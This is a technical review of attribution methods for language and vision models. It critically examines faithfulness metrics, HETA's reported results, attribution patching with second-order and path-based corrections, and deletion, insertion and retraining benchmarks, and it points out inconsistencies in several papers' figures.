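Both measures treat the attribution scores, which must lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities. Soft-NC randomly sets parts of the input to zero, with a higher chance of removal for tokens with higher scores. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should change a lot. Soft-NS does the reverse and is more likely to keep high-scoring tokens, so the prediction should change little. With D for the distance between the new prediction and the original, the measures are

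Soft-NC = D(important tokens removed) / D(everything removed)

Soft-NS = max(0, D(everything removed) − D(important tokens kept)) / D(everything removed)

D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For example, if removing everything moves the prediction by 0.8, removing the important tokens moves it by 0.6, and keeping them moves it by 0.2, both measures are 0.75.

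Zhao and Shan divide each result by the result for random scores and report the logarithm of that ratio, so 0 means no better than random. Pramanik and colleagues presumably use this logarithm too, because they say they follow the same procedure and their tables include negative values, and neither measure can be negative without the logarithm.

Random scores aren't a fair reference, however, because the measures also depend on how large the scores are. Huang and Chan showed this on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132 before any logarithm was taken, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. The random scores were larger on average, so the test kept about 80 words, instead of 18 for Integrated Gradients, and the prediction changed less as a result.

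Their correction raises a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. After this correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS for both models they tested. But on the corrected Soft-NC, Integrated Gradients and random scores tied at 0.499 for one of the models, and most methods beat random scores only when the share of words kept was above about half. Huang and Chan didn't test HETA, and Pramanik and colleagues don't report how many words each method kept.

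The original measures were also poor at distinguishing real attributions from random ones. Zhao and Aletras tested how often each measure scored a real attribution above a random one. The average was 53% for Soft-NC and 46% for Soft-NS, better than the older measures they replaced but close to the 50% expected by chance.

### DSA

Pramanik and colleagues also built a dataset of 2,000 paragraphs, each joining part of a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. In their example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, and the next sentence states that photosynthesis mainly occurs in a plant's leaves. The question is where photosynthesis takes place. A good attribution for "leaves" should fall on the science passage and not on the story.

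GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the researchers kept only the tokens both marked. Two human experts checked 200 examples. They agreed with 93% of the marked tokens, and the labels included 88% of the tokens the experts considered necessary.

The Dependent Sentence Attribution score, or DSA, is

DSA = share of the attribution on the marked tokens − share on the story

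The shares are fractions of a total of 1, so DSA must lie between −1 and 1. Pramanik and colleagues report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, and values above 2 for four other methods. An anonymous earlier draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, has the same formula and values. These values can't be the quantity the formula defines, though they may still rank the methods correctly if the software used a different scale.

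Even a correctly computed DSA would measure agreement with a person's idea of the evidence rather than faithfulness. A large language model probably knows where photosynthesis takes place without reading the passage. If it answers from the question alone, a faithful attribution should point to the question, but doing so would not raise the DSA score.

### The reported results

The three other benchmarks are LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio. In LongRA, a model completes a word pair, such as Japan and Tokyo, despite a distracting sentence in between. TellMeWhy asks why characters in short stories act as they do. In WikiBio, the model continues a biography. The table compares HETA with the best of the nine other methods in each column.

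| Model | LongRA, Soft-NC | TellMeWhy, Soft-NC | WikiBio, Soft-NC | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 10.3 vs 2.05 | 9.2 vs 1.89 | 3.80 vs 1.91 | 4.80 vs 3.60 |
| Phi-3 14B | 10.8 vs 2.15 | 9.5 vs 1.82 | 4.20 vs 1.85 | 4.25 vs 3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.9 vs 1.55 | 8.6 vs 1.28 | 3.70 vs 1.15 | 5.10 vs 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.1 vs 2.05 | 9.0 vs 1.82 | 3.90 vs 1.85 | 4.65 vs 3.50 |

On Soft-NS, HETA scored between 2.04 and 2.60, and no other method exceeded 1.20.

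These leads are very large if the figures are logarithms. Even in base 2, a Soft-NC of 10.3 would mean that removing the tokens HETA scored as important changed the prediction more than 1,000 times as much as removing random ones. In Huang and Chan's test on film reviews, the best method's uncorrected Soft-NC was only 2.6 times that of random scores.

The figures for the other methods are also unreliable. Five rows of the GPT-J results match an earlier table by Zhao and Shan to two decimals, four of them under different names:

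| Method named in the HETA results | Soft-NC on LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio | Method with these figures in *ReAGent* |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 1.42, 1.46, 0.49 | Gradient times input |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87, 1.54, 1.38 | Integrated Gradients |
| TDD-backward | 1.10, 1.89, 0.11 | Gradient SHAP |
| Attention rollout | 0.41, 0.25, 1.91 | LIME |
| fAML | 0.21, 0.05, 0.21 | Attention rollout |

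The Soft-NS figures in these rows also match, making 30 matches in all, too many to be a coincidence. Zhao and Shan's figures are averages over six models, only one of which is GPT-J. For the same five methods on Llama-3.1-70B, the LongRA Soft-NC figures match Zhao and Shan's averages for OPT-6.7B, an older model less than a tenth of the size. Four rows for Qwen2.5 are also identical to the corresponding rows for Phi-3.

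Zhao and Shan tested GPT-J separately on LongRA and measured a Soft-NC of 4.89 for Integrated Gradients and 5.48 for their own method, ReAGent. ReAGent replaces random groups of tokens and records how much the predicted word's probability falls. In the HETA results, the same two methods score 1.87 and 1.68. HETA's score of 10.3 is six times the ReAGent score in those results, but less than twice the score Zhao and Shan measured.

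Pramanik and colleagues write that ReAGent consistently ranks second. In their tables, it ranks second in only five of the 24 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, although it is second on DSA for all four models.

HETA's scores on these measures changed by less than 1% across different settings for how randomly a model picks its words, while those of the other methods changed by 2% to 5%. This difference is hard to interpret because, for a fixed prompt and a fixed next token, Integrated Gradients doesn't use these settings. The changes probably came from explaining different generated words, which should affect every method.

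### A smaller lead on deletion tests

HETA's lead almost disappears on more traditional deletion tests. On LongRA with GPT-J, HETA's deletion score was 0.60. Higher is better here, because the score measures the fall in the output. GiLOT (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which accounts for some words in the vocabulary being closer in meaning than others, scored 0.59. ReAGent scored 0.57 and Integrated Gradients 0.52.

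The difference of 0.01 between HETA and GiLOT is too small to show which is better, since Pramanik and colleagues report only that the standard deviation over three runs was below 0.04. It is also smaller than the loss from their approximations. Switching from the full Hessian to the low-rank version with windows lowered the deletion score by 0.03 on each of the four models.

### What the Hessian term adds

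To find out whether curvature helps, one has to compare HETA with a version that keeps the gate and the masking term but leaves out the Hessian. Pramanik and colleagues did this in one experiment, with results averaged over the four models:

| Version | Causal Pass@5 | Counterfactual deletion score | Overlap with marked evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Without the Hessian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
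| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Without the gate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Causal Pass@5 copies internal activations from a text with the evidence into a similar text without it, then measures the share of cases in which at least one of the method's top five tokens belongs to the evidence. The counterfactual test replaces the correct answer in the text with a plausible wrong one, then runs the deletion test.

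The best evidence that curvature contributes something is that removing the Hessian from HETA lowers Causal Pass@5 by 0.09, half of HETA's lead over ReAGent. But this removal hurts results less than either of the other two in every column, and HETA without the Hessian still beats ReAGent.

A second experiment, using Phi-3 and the TellMeWhy dataset, varied the weights while keeping their sum at 1. Instability is how much the scores vary when the embeddings change slightly, and rephrasing robustness is how closely the token rankings agree between active and passive versions of a sentence.

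| Hessian weight β | Masking weight γ | Faithfulness error | Instability | Rephrasing robustness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.022 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.254 | 0.087 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The Hessian without masking gave the worst result in every column, and its scores were about four times as unstable as those from masking. Some of this instability may come from the random signs in the estimator. Pramanik and colleagues promise to report how many random vectors they averaged, but never do. Combining the Hessian with masking gave the lowest error and the highest robustness, so the Hessian seems useful as an addition to masking rather than a replacement for it.

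The main ablation is less informative. Average Soft-NC on GPT-J is 9.78 for full HETA, 3.12 for the gate alone and 2.23 for masking alone. Pramanik and colleagues attribute these drops to removing the Hessian, but by their description, each reduced version lacks two components. The 9.78 average for full HETA also doesn't match their main results, where the three GPT-J figures of 10.3, 9.2 and 3.80 average 7.8.

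The meaning of "masking alone" is also unclear. According to its description, this version has no gate, while the experiment with different weights keeps the gate. Yet the two have identical instability, robustness and F1 values, so they may be the same version.

Two other rows in the ablation show roughly how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the method. One version removes the gate, and another gives every token the same gate. Both multiply all of a prompt's scores by a constant, so they must rank its tokens in the same order. Rephrasing robustness depends only on that ranking, yet it is reported as 0.68 for one version and 0.61 for the other. The gap is nearly as large as some of the differences Pramanik and colleagues attribute to curvature.

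In another test on GPT-J, they replaced the Hessian with squared gradients. The deletion score fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and F1 from 0.89 to 0.81, while the time fell from 455 to 240 seconds. They take this to confirm that true second derivatives matter. But squared gradients have a different scale, so the same weight of 0.5 can give them much more or much less influence relative to masking. Separating the effect of scale from the effect of removing second derivatives would require retuning the weight after the replacement.

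## Attribution patching and its second-order correction

A token's attribution score is hard to check because there is no agreed true value to compare it with. For a language model's internal parts, researchers can measure such a value by replacing the activation of a single part, running the rest of the model and recording how much the output changes. This experiment, called activation patching, uses two similar prompts. In the indirect-object task, for example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A corrupted version replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The researcher runs the original prompt, swaps in one attention head's output from the corrupted prompt and recomputes the later layers. If the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" drops sharply, the head contributes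 to the right answer.

The corrupted prompt is the baseline, so the measured effect is exact only for that pair of prompts and the chosen output. Heimersheim and Nanda warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the choice of output can mislead.

Every measurement takes its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, so measuring all of them is out of the question. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a first-order estimate instead:

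estimated effect = gradient·δ

Here δ is the part's corrupted activation minus its original one, and the gradient is the output's gradient with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every part of the model. The method is gradient times input with a different baseline, applied inside the network. It fails in the same ways, but here researchers can measure the size of the error.

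### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a score for each earlier token by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, as it is for a confident classifier.

If a token has an attention weight of 0.999 and patching its key lowers its score by 10, the weight drops by 0.956. The gradient estimate is a drop of 0.01, and adding the second-derivative term raises the estimate only to 0.06.

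Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B. Many of the queries and keys that attribution patching ranked far too low had patches that changed the attention weights a lot. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and multiplies the resulting change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, it would use the true drop of 0.956. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, because AtP\* recomputes only one simple step of the network exactly.

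AtP\* also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a part raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 indirectly, through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the total estimate to 0.01, and the part looks unimportant. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, only the direct effect of 1 remains.

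In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe another problem with attention, which they call self-repair. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. Removing the first token's score moves its weight to the second token, and the output stays at 1. Only removing both scores lowers it to 0. The gradient and Hessian for these two scores are both zero, because the output is 1 minus the third weight, and small changes to the scores leave that weight at zero.

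By the standard of activation patching, the gradient is right here, since changing either score alone has no effect. Edin and colleagues want a different quantity, the effect of changing several scores together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. If the third weight is 0.0001 instead of exactly 0, a temperature of 2 raises it to 0.007, so the gradient no longer nearly vanishes.
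- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant. Otherwise, removing one part makes the layer amplify the others, which hides part of the effect.
- It halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, such as queries and keys.

The halving corrects the double count seen earlier with x₁x₂. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 180, but gradient times input gives 360. The second-order term would subtract the extra 180, but halving gives the same result without a Hessian. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is only approximate when a part influences mainly the query or mainly the key.

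*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the fixed rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, and needs the same number of passes. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. A first-order estimate can therefore be almost useless for one kind of component, and changing the backward rules can fix it without computing second derivatives.

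### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Other repairs average the gradient over a path. Researchers developed them mainly to find circuits, the small sets of connections in a model that carry out a task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the first-order estimate to each connection, or edge, between two parts of the model, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines EAP with Integrated Gradients to get EAP-IG, which moves the activations in a straight line from their values on the corrupted prompt to their values on the original and averages the gradients along the way.

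In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one edge in the indirect-object task and found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of this line. Their method, EAP-GP, follows a path that depends on the model. The path starts at the original activation, and each step goes in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output for the corrupted activation.

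Each method's score is the share of GPT-2 Small's performance that remains when only 2.5% of the model's edges are kept and the rest are corrupted.

| Method | Indirect object | Time | Greater-than | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-GP gained little on the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, but gained a lot on the indirect-object task. Although EAP-IG and EAP-GP each used five steps, EAP-GP used almost five times as much computing time.

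EAP-GP averages the gradients along the bent path but multiplies them by the straight-line difference between the two activations, so its scores don't satisfy completeness. Unlike Integrated Gradients scores, they don't add up to the change in output. Each step also has a fixed length of 1, so five steps may not reach the corrupted activation. The scores can still rank edges well.

### The error as curvature

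Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the original gradient and estimate its error. Let M be the output as a function of one part's activation a. The Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = gradient·δ + ½ δ·H·δ + remainder

Activation patching measures how much the output metric changes when an activation changes by δ. Attribution patching estimates that change using only the first-order term, gradient·δ. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term, ½ δ·H·δ, which they compute from one Hessian–vector product.

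They also use the size of the missing term, relative to the estimate, as a reliability score:

R = |½ δ·H·δ| / |gradient·δ|

A small R suggests that attribution patching is accurate, and an R near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

For large changes, they split δ into K equal steps, compute the gradient and Hessian term at the start of each step, and add up the results. If the Hessian's rate of change is bounded along the path, the maximum error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

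The earlier softplus examples show what the extra steps add:

| Start and step | True change | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, step 1 | 0.380 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.379 | 0.37 |
| −1, step 20 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 44.7 | 18.8 | 7.3 |
| −10, step 12 | 2.13 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 1.98 | 6.0 |

The one-step correction is the earlier second-order estimate, which overshoots on the long step and misses nearly all of the change on the plateau. Using five steps fixes both cases because it takes derivatives along the way, as Integrated Gradients does. The reliability score depends on the ratio of the two derivatives, so it is high on the plateau even though both are tiny. It can therefore detect an error that the one-step correction can't repair.

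### Curvature inside a neuron and after it

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the network after the patched part, not from the part's own non-linear function. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, they compared the second derivative of the model's output with f″(z). The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and the output's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large. Correcting the estimates with ½ f″(z)δ² gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

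This test is unfair to local curvature. The expression ½ f″(z)δ² estimates a change in the neuron's own output, not in the model's output. By the chain rule, the second derivative of M with respect to z is

(slope of M after the neuron) · f″(z) + (curvature of M after the neuron) · f′(z)²

The slope in the first term differs between neurons and can be positive or negative, so leaving it out would weaken the correlation even if all the curvature came from f.

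Their other results suggest that f does matter. In Pythia-2.8B, attribution patching had a median error of 35.4% when they patched neurons' inputs, but only 6.2% when they patched their outputs. These are the same intervention, since a corrupted input produces the corrupted output, so the only difference is whether the estimate has to approximate f. The Hessian correction reduced the error for inputs to 15.6%, more than twice the error from applying f exactly and then using the ordinary gradient. As with AtP\*'s recomputed softmax, computing the nearest non-linear step exactly works better than correcting for its curvature.

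For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which comes after its own softmax, so any curvature has to come from later in the network. Their main tests therefore don't cover the saturated queries and keys that AtP\* was designed for.

### Errors for the most important heads

The main test metric is the average error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects in each prompt, divided by the range of the true effects. The Integrated Gradients baseline moves one head at a time and uses ten steps.

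| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
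| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The correction works very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the error more than doubles after one step, the same overshoot as in the softplus example. For factual recall, most of the error remains even after five steps.

Zhang and Wang also report error reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads, but those figures are medians over all heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error fell from 7.4% to 0.8%. The few heads with large effects, which researchers most want to find, improved much less.

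The remaining errors probably don't come from using too few steps. When only one head's activation changes, integrating the gradients along its path gives exactly the effect that activation patching measures. The error of both Integrated Gradients and the multi-step correction should therefore approach zero as the number of steps grows. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, however, Integrated Gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Possible causes include very sharp curvature between steps, numerical error, or a mismatch between the change being measured and the change used to compute the gradients. A better Taylor correction would help only with the curvature.

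With equal computation, the five-step correction and ten-step Integrated Gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two, by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. Zhang and Wang point out that on Pythia-410M the correction beat 35-step Integrated Gradients with less than a third of the computation, but ten-step Integrated Gradients had a lower error than both.

The comparison also depends on where Integrated Gradients computes its gradients. In the softplus example that starts at −10, the true change is 2.13, and the five-step correction gives 1.98 with ten backward passes. Integrated Gradients with ten gradients gives 2.67 if they are computed at the end of each step and 2.12 if they are computed in the middle. For smooth functions and many steps, the midpoint version has about one sixteenth of the correction's error at the same number of backward passes.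 So second derivatives have no general advantage over well-placed first derivatives.

### The cost for an 8-billion-parameter model

Zhang and Wang call Integrated Gradients infeasible for the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps for each head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days per task on one graphics card. But they also count ten backward passes per head for the five-step correction, which they did run on Llama. If they computed it separately for each head, it would take as many passes as Integrated Gradients.

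An appendix gives a different account, in which one Hessian–vector product covers all the heads at once and each head's correction is read off from its part of the result. This is much cheaper, but it doesn't compute the quantity they defined. For head i, the joint product gives

½ δᵢ·(Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + …)

while the correction for patching that head alone is only ½ δᵢ·Hᵢᵢδᵢ. The other terms are interactions with heads that activation patching leaves unchanged. For M = x₁x₂ at (0, 0), with a change of 1 in each input, patching either input alone has no effect. The joint product gives each a correction of ½.

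Integrated Gradients can be sped up in the same way. EAP-IG moves all the activations together, which makes it practical at any model size. Zhang and Wang exclude it from this comparison because its scores include interactions between heads, but corrections taken from a joint product include them too.

The reported timings don't show which version they ran. For Pythia-410M, the correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt, against 0.8 seconds for attribution patching, which is plausible only for a joint calculation. For the larger models, they report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction, but only about 25 hours in total for all their experiments.

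Computing the correction separately for each head makes little sense, because activation patching gives the exact effect with one forward pass per head, while even the one-step correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes. A second-order estimate saves computation only if the same passes cover many heads at once, and the estimate then includes the interaction terms between those heads.

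### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score could identify errors above 50% in 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the estimates with such errors (recall). It flagged 40% of all estimates, and nearly two thirds of those were false alarms, for a precision of 36%. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had errors above 50%, so flagging at random would have given a precision of 16%. The score is therefore useful for deciding which estimates to check, despite the false alarms.

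It can also miss large errors where the function has an inflection point. Suppose an attention weight is 0.5 and its score rises by 10. The weight can rise by at most 0.5, but the gradient predicts a rise of 2.5. The second derivative is zero at that point, so R is zero too.

The recommended workflow computes R for every part of the model and then applies the Hessian correction only where R is high. Zhang and Wang report that on GPT-2 this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the numerator of R is the absolute value of the correction, so computing R already requires computing the correction, and applying it selectively saves no computation. Selecting by R can save computation only if the parts with high R get a different follow-up, such as the multi-step version or, better, activation patching.

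### Recovering circuits

A more accurate estimate can change which parts researchers include in a circuit. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was a correct sign that the original estimate was suspect. The correction also raised the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%. On the greater-than task, five steps raised the overlap for the top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. The ranking of all the heads barely changed, so the benefit is mostly near the cutoff.

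A circuit also has to work when the rest of the model is corrupted. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), tests this at several circuit sizes, keeping only the highest-scoring edges each time. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully corrupted model and 1 if it matches the full model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the formulas for the benchmark's two scores. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, so higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out edges that work against the right answer.

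The table combines the CPR scores that Zhang and Wang report with those Edin and colleagues report for GIM. The two papers' scores for EAP-IG on these tasks differ by less than 0.1, so the comparison is reasonable.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
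| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

The five-step correction beat EAP-IG in five of the six settings, on both CPR and CMD. GIM, which uses no second derivatives, tied with it once and scored higher in the other five. On CMD, Edin and colleagues found GIM only about as good as EAP-IG.

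GIM looks much worse at estimating the effect of changing each head alone. In Zhang and Wang's tests of the top five heads, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is expected, because GIM estimates the effect of changing several parts together.

For circuits, the joint effect may be a better target than single-edge effects. In Edin and colleagues' table, exact activation patching of single edges scored 2.30 for GPT-2 but only 1.21 and 0.85 on the two Qwen tasks. EAP-IG, GIM and the five-step correction all beat exact patching on those two tasks, so their advantage there can't come from estimating single-edge effects more accurately.

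Other approaches also did better in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well, as did removing components whose contributions were unstable.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

Activation patching measures the true effect, so a few measurements can also show how wrong the other estimates are likely to be. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) used this idea in a method called Guided-AP, described in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Guided-AP uses some of a limited number of measurements on a sample that includes parts with small, medium and large estimated effects, instead of using them all on the largest. It adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate, then uses the remaining measurements on the parts with the largest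 estimates.

Suppose the sample has errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.9. Guided-AP adds 0.02 to each unmeasured estimate, whereas using the mean would add about 0.2 because of the single error of 0.9. Guided-AP's correction works if most errors on a prompt have the same sign, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang found to be common.

Guided-AP measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Gemma-2-9B. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of checking only the largest estimates for the same running time. Taking the median error from the largest estimates instead of a representative sample raised the average error in eight of nine settings. Guided-AP also had a lower error than the one-step correction, the multi-step correction and Integrated Gradients at the settings tested for those methods.

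Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. On the indirect-object task, checking the largest estimates took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to bring the average error down to 1% of the total effect. For subject–verb agreement, checking 32 neurons was enough and took about a third of Guided-AP's time. For factual recall, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%.

Errors also tend to recur from prompt to prompt. To estimate each head's average effect over many prompts, Guided-AP can measure the head's average error on some of them and use it to correct the estimates for the rest without further measurements. For factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But for Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect-object task, it increased the error by 52%, probably because Guided-AP had measured heads mainly on prompts where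 their estimates were large, and the errors there weren't typical.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang also tried estimating each head's average error from Hessian–vector products with random signs. The random signs make the interactions between heads cancel on average, but the interactions still add noise. These estimates improved the averages for Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect-object task, where the exact measurements had made them worse. For factual recall, they reduced the error by 46%, much less than the exact measurements did.

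## How attribution methods are scored

The pixels of a photograph and the words of a prompt have no measured effect like the one activation patching provides, so most studies test an attribution map indirectly. They remove the features the map ranks highest and record how the output changes.

### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

Take the linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄ at the input (6, 2, 1, 0.5), where the output is 15. Gradient times input gives the scores 6, 4, 3 and 2, so it ranks the features from first to last. Saliency gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 and ranks them in reverse. The deletion test sets one feature after another to zero, starting with the highest score:

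| Features removed | Output, gradient times input order | Output, saliency order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The deletion score is the area under this curve, which here is the average of the outputs after each removal. A lower score is better because a good ranking should make the output fall early. Gradient times input scores 4 and saliency scores 7.25.

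The insertion test starts with every feature at zero and restores the highest-scoring ones first. A higher average output is better. The output rises through 6, 10, 13 and 15 for gradient times input, an average of 11, and through 2, 5, 9 and 15 for saliency, an average of 7.75.

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in output over the deletion steps, including the start. Higher is better, and gradient times input scores 8.8 while saliency scores 6.2. AOPC equals the original output minus the average height of the deletion curve, so AOPC and that average height always agree on which method is better if they cover the same steps.

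All three depend only on the order of the features, so a map that gives the top feature 51% of the credit scores the same as one that gives it 99% if the order is unchanged.

### The replacement value

Zero was an arbitrary choice in this example. If the test replaces feature i with a value rᵢ, the output of a linear model with weights wᵢ falls by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The best deletion order therefore sorts the features by that product, which is the Integrated Gradients score with r as the baseline, so the test favours methods whose baseline matches its replacement value.

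Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved this for a replacement value of zero. With that value, four methods share the best score on every linear model: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time and records the change) and RISE (which averages the output over many random masks).

They also state that saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of removing it, but their proof has a sign error. This noise raises each feature by ½ on average, so in the example, starting with x₄ raises the output by 2. The saliency order gets a deletion score of 18.75, and the reverse order gets a better score of 17.5. If the test subtracts the noise instead, the claim is correct, and saliency beats gradient times input with a score of 11.25 against 12.5.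 The error doesn't affect the broader conclusion that changing the replacement value can change which method scores best, even for a linear model.

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They tried 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including zero, the mean colour, added noise, shuffled pixels and local averages. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly depending on the replacement.

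The insertion ranking was much more stable because about 80% of the score came from pictures whose activations in the network were far from those of any training picture. This is worrying because insertion starts with an empty image, so a method scores well mostly by quickly making these activations more normal. In deletion, 80% of the score came from the early steps, when the pictures were still fairly normal.

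Some studies subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, as Kim and colleagues did for Spectral IG. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 ways of replacing the removed features, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement.

A good replacement should remove information without creating a strange picture, and none of the standard ones did both. A generative model can leave the evidence in place: if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the model will replace snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead used gradient descent to create a picture for which the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero. This gave a better compromise, but each network needs its own replacement picture.

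### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to the altered pictures being unlike the training pictures. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%, so those pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

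Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network each time:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test pictures. A larger fall means a better map.

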